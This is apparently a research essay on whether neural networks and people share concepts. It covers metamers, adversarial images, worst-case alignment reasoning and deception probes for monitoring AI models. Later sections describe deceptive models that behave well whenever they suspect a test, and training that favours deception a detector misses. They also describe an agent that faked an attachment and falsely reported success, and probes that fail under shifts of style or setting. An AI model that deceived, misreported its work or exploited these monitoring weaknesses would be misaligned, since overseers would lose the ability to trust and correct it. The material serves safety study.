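The researchers also showed each network's metamers to the other networks. Like people, the other networks generally failed to recognise late-stage metamers from a standard network. Across 219 stages of vision networks and 144 stages of hearing networks, people tended to recognise a stage's metamers when other networks did. Much of the failure therefore occurs because each network is insensitive to some differences that nearly every other learner, human or machine, detects.

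People may also have private blind spots of this kind. Nobody can run the same search on a brain, because it requires access to the activations and knowledge of how they would change with the input. Feather and colleagues doubt that these blind spots are inevitable, because some changes in training and design reduced them considerably in networks. This shows that a recognition system can have fewer blind spots, but it doesn't show that people have few.

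In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) have begun to search for human metamers directly. A computer alters a photograph along directions taken from a network, a person tries to tell the result from the original, and the computer adjusts the size of the change until the person can barely tell them apart. The experiment covered nine components of variation, so it explored only a small neighbourhood of each photograph. It also tested whether two images look the same, which is a stricter criterion than whether they belong to the same category.

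### Metamers that several networks share

If each network has its own blind spots, a picture that is a metamer for several networks at once should depend less on those of any one network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea. The search adjusts the picture for ten steps to suit one network, then ten steps to suit the next, and cycles through the group thousands of times.

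They tested about 25 networks outside the group on the resulting metamers. Many of these networks recognised late-stage metamers from groups of convolutional networks, which process an image through small local filters. Averaged over all the groups, the other networks recognised about 42% of late-stage metamers, compared with below 20% in most earlier experiments. Groups of transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image directly, did worse. Metamers from ordinary transformers neither looked natural nor transferred well. Those from adversarially trained transformers looked natural, but other networks still often failed to recognise them.

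So part of what convolutional networks keep is common to many networks, and the search can isolate that part by requiring several networks to agree. It is less clear how much of it people share, because Lukas and colleagues tested recognition only with networks. They relied on the earlier finding that people and other networks tend to recognise the same metamers, but their transformer images looked natural and networks still recognised them poorly, which is a reason to doubt that this always holds.

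How private a network's blind spots appear also depends on the search method. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes a gradient-free search that changes a network's representation at a chosen layer as much as possible while preserving the response of a unit further on. The resulting images are not metamers in the sense used above, because the search keeps one unit's response fixed instead of a whole layer's. But when the chosen layer is a late one in a standard network, other networks recognise these images far better than they recognise late-layer metamers, even though the images are further from the originals. Low recognition of metamers shows that a network has many private ones, but not what share of all its metamers they make up.

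### Images that nobody would meet

One might object that if two learners agree about everything that occurs in the world, it doesn't matter in practice whether they disagree about a picture that looks like television static. A camera would never produce such a picture, and people have no stable opinion about whether it shows a dog.

The objection is about the stated set of inputs, X, and one can answer it by searching a smaller set. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, did this with an image generator trained on photographs. Their search adjusts the generator's 130 input numbers instead of pixels, so every candidate is an image the generator can produce. They took two classifiers and two classes, such as "lion" and "container ship", and searched for an image that one classifier confidently called a lion and the other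 a container ship.

The search needs only the classifiers' output probabilities. It tries 22 images per round for at most 500 rounds, or up to 11,000 images per run. The researchers ran it for all six pairs of four adversarially trained classifiers and selected 1,008 images on which the paired classifiers disagreed as intended. Sixty people then chose between the two classes, with ten people judging each image.

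Each person's answer matched the majority choice of the other nine people about 86% of the time, so people seem to have interpreted the images in similar ways. The classifiers matched people's answers on only 48.6% to 51.3% of the trials with images designed to make the classifiers disagree. Even when all ten people agreed, the classifiers matched their answer only about 50% of the time.

The mean over the four classifiers had to be 50%, because the two classifiers in each comparison always give opposite answers and each person agrees with exactly one of them. But this does not explain why all four scored about the same. If one of them had drawn the line between classes where people do, people would have agreed with it in nearly all its comparisons, and the others would have scored below 50%. In simulations by Reznik and colleagues, such a classifier matched people 86% to 88% of the time,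 far more often than any of the four did.

The researchers also tested 17 other adversarially trained classifiers that had played no part in the search. These matched individual people on 67% of trials, while two people matched each other on 81%. This suggests that the disagreement is partly specific to the classifiers used in the search and partly more general. On these images, the 17 classifiers matched each other no more often than they matched people, also 67% of the time.

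Adversarial training gives no protection here because it covers only small neighbourhoods of the training images. For these classifiers, a neighbourhood contained every picture that differed from the training image by at most 4/255 of the full range at each pixel. A generated blend of a lion and a ship lies far outside these neighbourhoods, where the training objective does not specify the boundary between classes. Consistent with this, Reznik and colleagues found no sign that the more robust of the 17 classifiers matched people better.

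The objection still has some force, since many of these images are strange hybrids that would not occur in photographs. However, people do have opinions about them, so the objection cannot rest on the claim that they have none. The same kind of search can also distinguish between models that random samples cannot tell apart. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) reports that synthetic faces designed so that models would disagree made it easier to tell which models judge the similarity of faces as people do. No model matched people's judgements as closely as the consistency of those judgements would allow.

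### Does adversarial training make abstractions shared?

The high scores for adversarially trained networks on arbitrary metamers suggest that robust networks may learn similar representations. In 2022, Haydn Jones and colleagues proposed that this holds for all robust networks for a given task, whatever their design or starting weights, because adversarial robustness constrains a network so strongly. They found high similarity among robust convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and much less among ordinary ones.

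*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* tests this on two further datasets, with more measures of similarity, and also compares the networks' predictions. Predictions on ordinary photographs agreed less as robustness increased, though they should have agreed more if robust networks had converged. On ImageNet, representations became more similar with robustness, but on the other two datasets, three of the four measures showed no clear trend.

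Metamers gave the opposite result. Each search started from a photograph of another class instead of noise. The images produced for ordinary networks looked almost the same as the starting photograph, while those for robust networks contained visible pieces of the target, such as the fins and texture of a fish. The networks' predictions on these images agreed more as robustness increased, but were still far from identical.

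The same change in training reduced agreement on typical data and raised it on searched inputs. This is unusual, since one would expect a shared abstraction to improve both. Some of the fall on typical data is probably due to lower accuracy, because networks that make more mistakes have more chances to disagree. But when the researchers replaced the robust networks' final layer with a newly trained one, agreement rose above that of both the original robust networks and the ordinary ones, even though accuracy fell slightly. The robust networks' representations therefore supported more agreement than their original final layers produced.

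This helps make sense of a study that compared networks with animal brains. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, used recordings from V4 and IT, two areas of the visual cortex involved in recognising objects, in two macaques as they looked at 3,200 images of objects in eight categories. For each pair of categories, such as cars and chairs, the researchers found the direction in the neural activity that best separates the two. An image's position along this direction is its decision variable, which measures roughly how car-like or chair-like the brain's response to it is. They did the same for each network, then correlated the positions within each category, so two systems score high only if the same cars are unusually chair-like in both.

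| Comparison | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| One macaque with the other | 0.57 |
| Ordinary networks with the macaques | 0.29 |
| Adversarially trained networks with the macaques | 0.27 |
| Adversarially trained networks with each other | 0.69 |

The nine adversarially trained networks were more alike than the two macaques were, but no closer to the macaques than ordinary networks were. This method fits a new decision direction to each network, as the earlier experiment fitted a new final layer, which may be why robust networks appear so similar in both. Two macaques are too few to establish how much brains normally differ, and the robust networks had similar training procedures. Still, the robust networks seem to be converging on something other than the abstractions of biological vision.

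Evidence from people is somewhat more favourable. Feather and colleagues found that adversarial training made late-stage metamers more recognisable to people in every vision network they tested, although never as recognisable as natural images. Training with random changes of the same size had no such benefit. But among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers.

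Adversarial training plausibly removes many of a network's private blind spots, which makes its metamers easier for all other learners, including people, to recognise. But removing these blind spots does not determine which features the networks will share instead. In Wentworth's terms, adversarial training seems to help with convergence between machines more than with human-compatibility.

### Attacks that look meaningful to people

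Another approach tries to make the remaining failures harmless. If the only way to get a network to classify an image as a car is to alter the image until people also see a car, then the network's label matches what people see. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) designed image classifiers with this aim in *Ensemble everything everywhere*.

Their classifier receives each image at several resolutions at once, from 32 pixels across down to 4, with random noise and small random shifts in position, contrast and colour. This loosely imitates an eye that keeps moving and sees most of a scene blurred. A change that fools the classifier has to work at all the resolutions, which rules out many patterns of fine noise.

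The design also uses the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan observed that when an attack changes the final output from "dog" to "car", earlier layers still mostly indicate a dog. They therefore trained a small classifier on each of several layers and combined the classifiers' scores with a rule called CrossMax. For each class, CrossMax rescales the scores and then takes one of the highest, such as the third highest, instead of the average, so that one badly wrong layer cannot determine the result alone.

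When the researchers searched for images that these classifiers would confidently label, the results contained recognisable features of the class. They also reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, without adversarial training, under attacks that could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of the full range. They hypothesised that a network whose adversarial images usually make sense to people will also be robust.

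Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) tested this independently in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. They trained classifiers with the published code, and the standard attack gave results close to those reported for that code. But the attack's search kept getting stuck, because the randomness in the classifier made its response to small changes in the image very jagged, and CrossMax made it even more jagged. They then improved the search, and the table shows the accuracy that remained after each improvement, on 100 test images per dataset.

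| Search | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| Standard set of attacks | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Longer gradient search | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Search on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaged over the classifier's randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Further refinements | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The classifiers are the same from the second row of the table to the last. Only the search improved, and known techniques were enough to find the failing inputs. An early version of the test allowed changes up to ten times larger than it should have, an error that Fort discovered. The table comes from the corrected version.

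The result also undermines the hypothesis that meaningful attacks imply robustness. Some of the new adversarial images contained changes that people could interpret, such as dog-like features on a cat, but others did not. The earlier unlimited search had produced meaningful pictures because it could make large changes, so those pictures revealed little about what small changes could do. Zhang and colleagues did not test the versions of the design that also used adversarial training, which Fort and Lakshminarayanan had reported to be somewhat more robust.

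### Why adversarial images transfer between networks

A typical adversarial image is a photograph with changes too small for a person to notice. It is in effect a metamer for the person, but the network treats it as a different object. With a network's metamer, the network treats the image like the original and the person does not. Adversarial images therefore expose errors in translation from people to networks, and network metamers expose errors in the other direction.

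An image computed to fool one network often fools others, including networks of a different design. A well-known explanation, which Lukas and colleagues cite from 2019 work by Andrew Ilyas and others, is that these adversarial images exploit real patterns in the data that people do not perceive. If the images exploited accidental flaws instead, it would be surprising for them to fool several networks, because independent training runs should not produce the same flaws.

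Suppose that photographs of cars tend to contain a faint, regular texture, perhaps because of the way paint reflects light. The texture predicts the label, so training favors networks that detect it, even if no person notices it. An attacker who adds the texture to a photograph of a dog will then fool every network that learned it. These networks share a feature that works on typical data but that people don't use.

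So agreement between networks is weak evidence that they have a human concept, even when it survives a search for disagreement. Wentworth's hypothesis makes separate claims about convergence between learners and compatibility with human concepts. Learners that converged on predictive patterns imperceptible to humans would satisfy the first claim but not the second. He could reply that a learner with broader tasks and more varied data would rely less on such patterns, because they may not predict much beyond the dataset. That is possible, but transfer between classifiers cannot show whether it is true.

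Transfer is far from complete, and the degree to which attacks transfer between networks is a measure of the networks' similarity. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022) uses this measure to compare 69 network designs. Changing the design reduced transfer more than changing the starting weights or training settings did. Lukas and colleagues note that attacks computed on a single network can transfer poorly and that computing them on several networks together helps, as it does for metamers.

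Adversarial images often transfer between networks, while late-stage metamers mostly don't. This may be because an adversarial image adds a feature that the network detects, and networks trained on the same data are likely to detect the same predictive features. A metamer that starts from noise can differ from the original image in anything the network ignores, and training constrains much less how a network responds to patterns that never occur in the data. If so, learners should share more of what they detect than of what they ignore. The experiments above fit this explanation, but none of them tested it directly.

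### Language models

Language models are harder to search in this way because text consists of separate words, and one cannot change a word slightly. Researchers can instead look for controversial sentence pairs, where two models disagree about which sentence is more probable, and ask people to choose between them. Tal Golan and colleagues did this in 2023 with nine language models. GPT-2, a model from 2019, was the most human-like, but even it had clear failures. Current models are so much more capable that these results are only weak evidence about them.

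The closest recent evidence uses ordinary text. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compares which sentences models and human readers pick out of the same texts, using 18 model configurations from 11 companies. The median agreement was 0.093 between two models and 0.040 between two readers. Agreement between models rose from 0.056 for two models from 2024 to 0.178 for two from 2026, more than four times the agreement between readers. Agreement between models and readers also rose, but levelled off at about the level between two readers.

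The study controlled for length and position in the text and found that none of eleven surface features distinguished the sentences only models chose from those only readers chose. The models evidently share some basis for choosing that readers don't. Adversarially trained vision networks similarly resemble each other more than they resemble a macaque.

The levelling off is not necessarily a failure, because readers differ from each other, and even a perfect imitation of a typical reader would agree with other readers only as much as they agree among themselves. The continued rise in agreement between models is more revealing, because it means that models increasingly resemble each other in ways that agreement with readers does not explain. These figures are averages over texts that were not chosen to make the models disagree. A much more demanding test would be to search for texts on which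 two current models disagree, then ask human readers the same question about them.

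## What decides whether an average is enough

A search can find inputs on which even near-identical networks disagree, but whether those inputs matter depends on what the networks are used for. A phone that sorts holiday photographs can mislabel a few without harm, and nobody has much reason to design photographs that confuse it. If a program approves changes to a power station's controls, a single mistake could cause a disaster, and an attacker has a strong reason to look for inputs that cause one.

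The choice among the four readings for a given use depends on how much harm one failure does, who or what selects the inputs, how the developers selected the learner, and whether people notice failures in time to correct them.

### What one failure costs

If people use a shared concept a billion times and translation fails in one use in a million, they should expect about 1,000 failures. If each failure is a poor answer that wastes a minute of someone's time, the failures waste about 17 hours in total. The average is enough here because the losses are small and add up.

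If a single failure is irreversible, the relevant measure is the chance of no failures at all. With a failure rate of one in a million and a billion independent uses, this chance is (1 − 10⁻⁶) to the power of a billion, or about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is less than 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. To keep the chance of any failure below 1%, the failure rate would have to be about 10⁻¹¹, or 100,000 times lower. Testing could hardly establish such a rate. Being 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million random tests without a failure. For 10⁻¹¹, it takes about 300 billion, which is 300 times the number of uses.

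The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) proposes to estimate such probabilities from a network's structure, without finding an input that causes a failure. In one example, an output is catastrophic only if it is extreme in 20 directions at once. If the features behind each direction are independently active 1% of the time, the probability is 10⁻⁴⁰. This estimate is so low mainly because it assumes independence. A single cause that activated all 20 could make the probability as high as 1%. In experiments up to 2024, the Center's methods had not beaten importance sampling, a standard technique that samples rare cases more often and then corrects for the oversampling.

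Safeguards can also lower the rate, but Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, stress that layers of protection help only to the extent that their failures are uncorrelated. Suppose a billion uses would produce an expected 1,000 irreversible failures without safeguards, and two checks each miss one failure in 1,000. If they miss failures independently, one in a million gets past both, and the expected number falls to 0.001. If both checks miss the same failures, the expected number is 1, and the chance of at least one is about 63%. Convergence between AI systems can therefore be a disadvantage, since systems with the same concepts may also miss the same failures.

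### Who selects the inputs, and what selects the learner

People who assume the worst about AI do so for several reasons, which they often confuse. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris separates two of them.

An average is not enough when something is optimising against us. If ten clever people check a misaligned AI's plans for hidden dangers, the AI will probably find a harmful plan that all ten miss. This is true even if only a tiny share of possible plans are harmful, because the AI is looking for those plans.

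The other is that most of the possibilities happen to be bad. Some researchers expect training to produce deceptive models, which behave well in training to pursue other goals later, because they think most of the models that training could find are deceptive. This argument doesn't assume that training selects for deceptive models. If half the models training could find were aligned, it would have a 50% chance of producing an aligned one.

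The distinction between average and worst cases matters differently for learners and inputs. Training doesn't search for a learner that would deceive us, so the important question is how often it produces one, not whether one could exist. For example, the dissimilar networks that Nielsen and her co-authors built by hand are little reason to worry about a particular model until someone shows that training often produces such networks.

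Inputs are different because an adversary may well choose them. Users often find ways around a model's restrictions soon after its release, and together they can search far longer than the developer's testers did. The model itself can also determine when it fails. The Alignment Research Center points out that a capable, deceptive model may behave well whenever it suspects a test. It could wait to misbehave until an event that testers cannot fake, such as someone publishing the solution to a cryptographic puzzle.

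A deceptive model might not need to recognise tests to pass them. If it misbehaves at random on one input in 10 million, a million tests have only about a 10% chance of revealing this, but a billion uses would produce about 100 failures. Removing some of a deceptive model's opportunities to misbehave also achieves little, because it can use the rest.

Shlegeris lists other reasons to study bad cases, which apply even if those cases seem unlikely. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, although this is usually false, because a method that is secure under that assumption is also secure under milder ones. Someone who thinks disaster unlikely may still work on unusually bad scenarios, since effort makes little difference where things will go well anyway. Improbable failures can also add up. If a project can fail in 100 independent ways, each with a 1% chance, at least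 one will happen about 63% of the time.

These reasons call for different answers to the complaint that a scenario is far-fetched. Someone who faces an adversary can reply that the adversary is selecting for far-fetched cases. A cryptographer can agree that the scenario is unlikely and solve it anyway. If the worry is that most learners are bad, the complaint is a real objection, and the two sides should argue about what training produces.

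### How far an average stretches

Between random inputs and a determined adversary lies the ordinary case in which inputs in use differ somewhat from those in measurement. Let p(x) be the probability of an input x when someone measures the error, and q(x) its probability in use. Suppose no input becomes more than K times as likely, so that q(x) ≤ K p(x) for every x. Write d(x) for the translation error between two given learners, which lies between 0 and 1, and ε for its mean in measurement. Then

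mean error in use = Σ q(x) d(x) ≤ Σ K p(x) d(x) = K Σ p(x) d(x) = Kε.

For example, suppose the mean error over a large collection of photographs is 0.0001, and 1% of them show night scenes. For a customer who photographs only at night, each of these pictures is 100 times as likely, so K is 100 and the mean error is at most 0.01. It is exactly 0.01 if all the errors occur at night, so improving the bound requires knowing something about where the errors are.

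Once K reaches 1/ε, here 10,000, the bound is 1 and gives no information. An unrestricted searcher can make K much larger. Presenting one chosen photograph x raises its probability from p(x) to 1, so K is 1/p(x). If p(x) is one in a trillion, K is a trillion and the bound is 100 million. If the measurement distribution never produces the photograph, no finite K exists.

Learning theorists use the same cap, usually written as σ = 1/K, to study data that falls between random and fully adversarial. According to *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (2021), the cap stops an adversary from concentrating on one worst-case input, so a learner can do almost as well as on random data, even if the adversary reacts to what the learner does. *Smoothed Online Classification can be Harder than Batch Classification* (2024) notes that this protection disappears as σ approaches zero, because the adversary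 can then put all the weight on a single input.

The cap has to hold for every input. If the two distributions are only similar overall, an adversary can mix worst-case inputs into ordinary ones, as *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* (2023) describes. Suppose 99% of users behave normally and the other 1% all submit the same failing input. The stream of inputs looks almost normal, but the mean error rises from 0.0001 to about 0.01, and every attack succeeds. Limiting the average ratio gives an intermediate guarantee. If q(x)/p(x) averages 100 over the inputs in use, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the mean error by √(100 × 0.0001), or 0.1.

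The bound also covers weak search. If someone draws 100 random inputs and submits the worst, each input is at most 100 times as likely to be submitted as to come up in a single draw, so K is 100. Quantilizers, proposed agents that choose at random from the best few per cent of ordinary actions, rely on the same limit. But a search that adjusts pixels step by step can reach pictures that random draws would almost never produce, so the number of steps does not limit K.

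The same reasoning applies to the choice of a learner. If a developer trains 100 models and keeps one, by any criterion, the chance of keeping a particular kind of model is at most 100 times its chance in a single run. For example, if one run in 10,000 produces a deceptive model, the chance of keeping one is at most 1%. This limit doesn't apply if the developer trains a model against a detector of deception, because each training step then changes the model to satisfy the detector. Although deception isn't the goal, this favours models whose deception is hard to detect, and it may produce a deceptive model that the detector misses and that ordinary training would almost never have produced.

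In practice, K is hard to determine because nobody knows the probability of each possible photograph or text. One can estimate it for broad categories, such as night scenes, as long as the examples within each category stay much the same. A new camera or a new slang word can break this assumption without anyone noticing.

### Low-stakes alignment

Paul Christiano's *low stakes alignment* (2021) describes a setting in which an average is enough. It calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, so that all that matters is average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

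His formal version has three quantities. T is the number of decisions the system makes. ρ is the most that one decision can change the expected value of the future, assuming that the system acts as an aligned one would afterwards. And k is the latency, the number of decisions that pass before the system has learned from a given one. The goal is to lose no more than about

ρk√T

in total, compared with an aligned system. If one decision can cost at most $1 and the latency is 1,000 decisions, this comes to about $32 million over a billion decisions, or 3 cents each. Over a trillion decisions, it is a billion dollars, or a tenth of a cent each. The loss per decision shrinks because the system keeps learning. But if one decision could let an AI seize control, ρ would be everything at stake and the bound would be useless.

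Retraining makes average performance sufficient. When the inputs change, the system may perform badly until it learns from the new ones, but the delay does little harm because not much depends on any one decision, so no one needs to anticipate difficult inputs. In this setting, a translation between human and machine concepts could be good enough even if a search could find inputs that break it, as long as someone kept refitting it to current data.

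The √T guarantee is a theorem only for convex losses, which have no local minima for training to get stuck in. Neural network losses are not convex, but Christiano thought it was reasonable to expect a similar bound, and the experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with it.

A good objective is still needed when stakes are low. Christiano argues that retraining would meet the goal if the training signal correctly reflected how good each decision was, and he regards finding a good enough signal as the main remaining difficulty. Retraining cannot correct a mistake that nobody recognises. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change must happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. AI could still cause great harm there if people did not understand the pieces. An average over inputs is enough in such a world, provided it averages the true error, including the part that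 human evaluators miss.

### Assuming that an AI's concepts are alien

The Alignment Research Center started from a much more pessimistic position in its best-known work, *Eliciting latent knowledge*, where Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train an AI to report what it knows, whatever concepts it has learned. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor forecasts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and a search picks the sequence whose forecast looks best to people. Some sequences would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To forecast the video correctly, the predictor must in some sense know about the tampering. The researchers want to add a reporter, a part of the network that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

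People can supply correct answers only for situations they understand, and two different reporters fit those answers perfectly. A direct translator converts the predictor's latents into human concepts. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video. They give the same answer on every training example, so the average difference between them on that data is zero. They differ when tampering leaves no trace a person could see. The system's own search for good-looking plans leads towards those cases, even without an outside attacker.

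Christiano and colleagues look for a solution through a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a plausible case where it fails. One such case, however unlikely, is enough to reject the method. For instance, the breaker may assume that the predictor models only atoms and has no latent for "diamond". The researchers doubt that a mismatch this deep will occur. They worry most about messy mismatches, in which part of a network's computation matches no human concept and has no short explanation.

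One proposed method penalises complicated reporters. A direct translator needs only the definitions of the relevant human concepts, whereas a human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason, so the penalty should favour the translator. The breaker replies that the translation may grow longer as the predictor grows, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size, so with a large enough predictor the penalty would favour the simulator. Under the natural abstraction hypothesis, large networks would keep concepts close to human ones, so the translation would stay short and the penalty should still favour the translator.

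Christiano and colleagues give several reasons for this strict standard. A method that works for AI at a human level may fail soon afterwards, before there is time to develop another. Worst-case work can also be faster, because inventing one way to fail is often easier than predicting what real networks will learn, and very simple examples are enough. In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano adds that even failure would be useful if it revealed simple cases where misalignment seems unavoidable. In Shlegeris's terms, this is mainly the cryptographer's reason. It doesn't imply that training is adversarial or that alien concepts are likely.

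Some people do think they are likely. According to Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, expects that human concepts would take a long description in an AI's internal language, and that the AI's goals would therefore diverge from ours in unfamiliar situations. Someone with this view would defend the same assumption as a forecast, and evidence about how real networks represent things would count for or against it.

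Many people have told Christiano that his task is impossible. A solution that is acceptable in the worst case is also acceptable on average, but one may not exist. In 2021, he estimated perhaps a 50% chance that one exists for eliciting latent knowledge, and conceded that his optimism about worst-case alignment more broadly came largely from intuition. He and his coauthors hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022. In 2024, the Center was still looking for a way around the problem and suggested measuring the risk of tampering directly. Even a skilled tamperer might get caught once in a trillion attempts, so developers could try to estimate and reduce that probability.

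Critics also object that real networks do not simulate atoms or reason from axioms. Christiano replies that a method that fails on simple kinds of reasoning is unlikely to work on complicated ones. This is plausible, but it is hard to tell which simple cases are possible. In one of his own stories, an AI simulated the world in atomic detail, but he later realised that no computer could do this for a world containing itself. He changed the story to give the AI a less detailed model that was still alien to people. In ordinary computer science, the worst case can be specified precisely, for example as a particular network of roads on which a route-finding program runs slowly. A story about an AI can never be that precise, so researchers may disagree about whether a method has failed.

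The worst-case standard can also reject useful methods. If a method fails only for learners that training produces once in a million runs, a developer might reasonably use it. Christiano accepts that theory may not be enough, and sees about a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights are coming and only empirical work will matter.

Assuming the worst case is a sensible way to test a method meant to work on every future system, but a poor way to estimate the danger from any particular one. Evidence that typical learners form similar concepts makes it less likely that a particular system's predictor has alien concepts. But that evidence doesn't address which inputs the reporter will face. Even if the vault's predictor is a typical learner, its planner searches for whatever looks good to people, so the reporter has to be right on the inputs this search finds.

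## Monitoring and auditing models through shared concepts

The reporter in the vault example would translate everything an AI knows into human terms. Developers already monitor models in use with probes, which are far simpler tools that each read a single concept. Developers and outside experts also audit models, usually before release, by examining them for behaviour that nobody intended. Both practices depend on the model having concepts close to ours, and how close they need to be depends on the failures that monitoring or auditing is supposed to catch.

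### How a deception probe works

To build a deception probe, researchers label a set of responses as deceptive or honest, run them through the model and record the activations h at one layer, typically a few thousand numbers. They then fit weights w and a constant b so that the score

s = w·h + b

is high for the deceptive responses and low for the honest ones. In use, the monitor computes this score for each token and raises an alarm when it passes a threshold. This is very cheap, because the model has to compute h anyway.

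Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, built such probes for AI agents that carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps. In one task, an agent had to forward a return label to a friend, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user so. Another wrote a text file, gave it the original filename and reported that it had sent the printable label, which earned it the higher score for completing the task. The researchers trained separate probes for false claims, concealment and evasive wording, using labels from an AI judge that compared the agents' reports with the record of their actions.

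The labels express a human concept, but fitting can return any direction in the activations that separates the two sets of examples. If the model has a latent close to our concept of deception and represents it linearly, the probe will probably find it. Otherwise the probe may pick up something that accompanies deception in those examples, such as a failed tool call or an overconfident tone. Both kinds of probe would fit the training data, just as the direct translator and the human simulator both fit the answers that people can supply.

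The choice of examples matters for the same reason. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) studies lie detection with Liars' Bench, a dataset in which a reply counts as a lie if someone instructed the model to deceive and it then got wrong a statement it otherwise gets right. A probe trained on such replies might detect the instruction instead of the lie, so the study also scores its probes on three kinds of lie that were not in their training data. This check is incomplete because the dataset has examples of all three kinds for only one of the four models.

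AgentDecept relies on shared concepts in another way. Zhang and colleagues replayed the agents' transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open-weight model, and trained the probes on its activations. The probes therefore detect how GLM represents another model's words. If an agent had information that left no trace in the transcript, GLM's activations could not reveal it.

### Misses and false alarms

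Researchers usually summarise a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random deceptive example above a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. A probe with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the thresholds a developer could use in practice.

Zhang and colleagues report that the probe reached an AUROC of 0.979 on replayed transcripts from a Gemini model. But at a threshold that flagged 2% of honest transcripts, it caught only 56.8% of the deceptive ones, and at a threshold that flagged 1%, it caught 18.9%.

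Suppose an agent produces a million transcripts and one in 1,000 is deceptive. At the looser threshold, the probe would catch 568 of the 1,000 deceptive transcripts and raise about 20,000 false alarms, so about one alarm in 36 would be real. At the stricter threshold, it would catch 189 and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so about one alarm in 54 would be real. Tightening the threshold lowers the share of alarms that are real because some honest transcripts have the highest scores. These figures may be imprecise, because the catch rates match 21 and 7 out of 37, and the test could have included as few as 37 deceptive transcripts.

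Results from 2025 looked much better. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested deception probes on Llama 3.3 70B, another open-weight model. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. Part of the difference probably comes from the choice of honest examples. Ordinary chat is easier to tell from a deceptive report because the two have little in common. A monitor for agents has to tell an honest account of a failed task from a dishonest one, which is harder because the two are alike in almost everything except honesty.

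### When the data change

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) tested deception probes on three settings absent from their training data. Two concern a model that has made an illegal insider trade, and the third is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. For comparison, the researchers trained probes on data from each setting, using only the 100 directions in which the activations varied most.

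| Setting | AUROC, probe trained on other data | AUROC, probe trained on the setting's own data |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, confirming | 0.874 | 0.936 |
| Insider trading, reporting | 0.706 | 0.950 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 |

In all three settings, the activations contain enough information to separate deceptive from honest responses fairly well. The probe fails because the direction it learned on other data is wrong for these settings. In the terms used earlier, the model may well have the abstraction, but a translation fitted on one sample does not extrapolate to another.

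A change of writing style alone can reduce probes on a model with 27 billion parameters to chance performance, according to earlier work reviewed in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026). Training on examples in many styles restored nearly perfect detection. Other work in the same review suggests that a new context rotates and rescales the direction for truth without destroying it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google, reports that probes struggle with very long inputs and with conversations of many turns. More varied training data is a sensible remedy for all these problems, but it requires developers to anticipate the variation.

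### Carrying a probe to another model

If models share concepts, a probe trained on one should work on another. Transferring a probe tests convergence more directly than a similarity score does, because the probe has to make correct decisions about particular inputs. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) reports such a test, run without fitting a translation between the models.

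Raw activations are not interchangeable. When Bakker and Louizos moved ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have equally wide layers, the probes performed at chance. They therefore described each input by its relation to a fixed set of 300 or 600 other inputs, called anchors. Let g(x) be the activations from all of a model's layers, joined into one long list. The new coordinate of x for anchor a is the angle between the two lists:

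arccos( g(x)·g(a) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(a)‖) ).

Every model then has the same coordinates, regardless of how many layers it has, so a probe trained on one model's angles can run unchanged on another's. The new model only has to process the anchors once, and nobody has to label its outputs.

They tested probes for the correct answer to a trivia question, for unsafe responses, and for whether a half-finished solution to a math problem would turn out to be correct. For each target model, they picked the probe that had done best on the other models in the pool. The table shows AUROC.

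| Task | Probe trained on the same model | Probe from another model in the pool | Probe from the pool, run on GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct trivia answer | 0.937 | 0.896 | 0.944 |
| Unsafe response, BeaverTails prompts | 0.949 | 0.864 | 0.575 |
| Unsafe response, Toxic-chat prompts | 0.875 | 0.836 | 0.669 |
| Mathematics solution will be correct | 0.818 | 0.780 | 0.524 |

Within the pool, the carried probes kept at least 85% of their above-chance performance, on average, for each type of task. This is good evidence that typical language models organise this information in similar ways. The comparisons between vision and language models found convergence mainly in which inputs are neighbours, but these probes depend on the angles themselves, so language models must roughly agree on those too.

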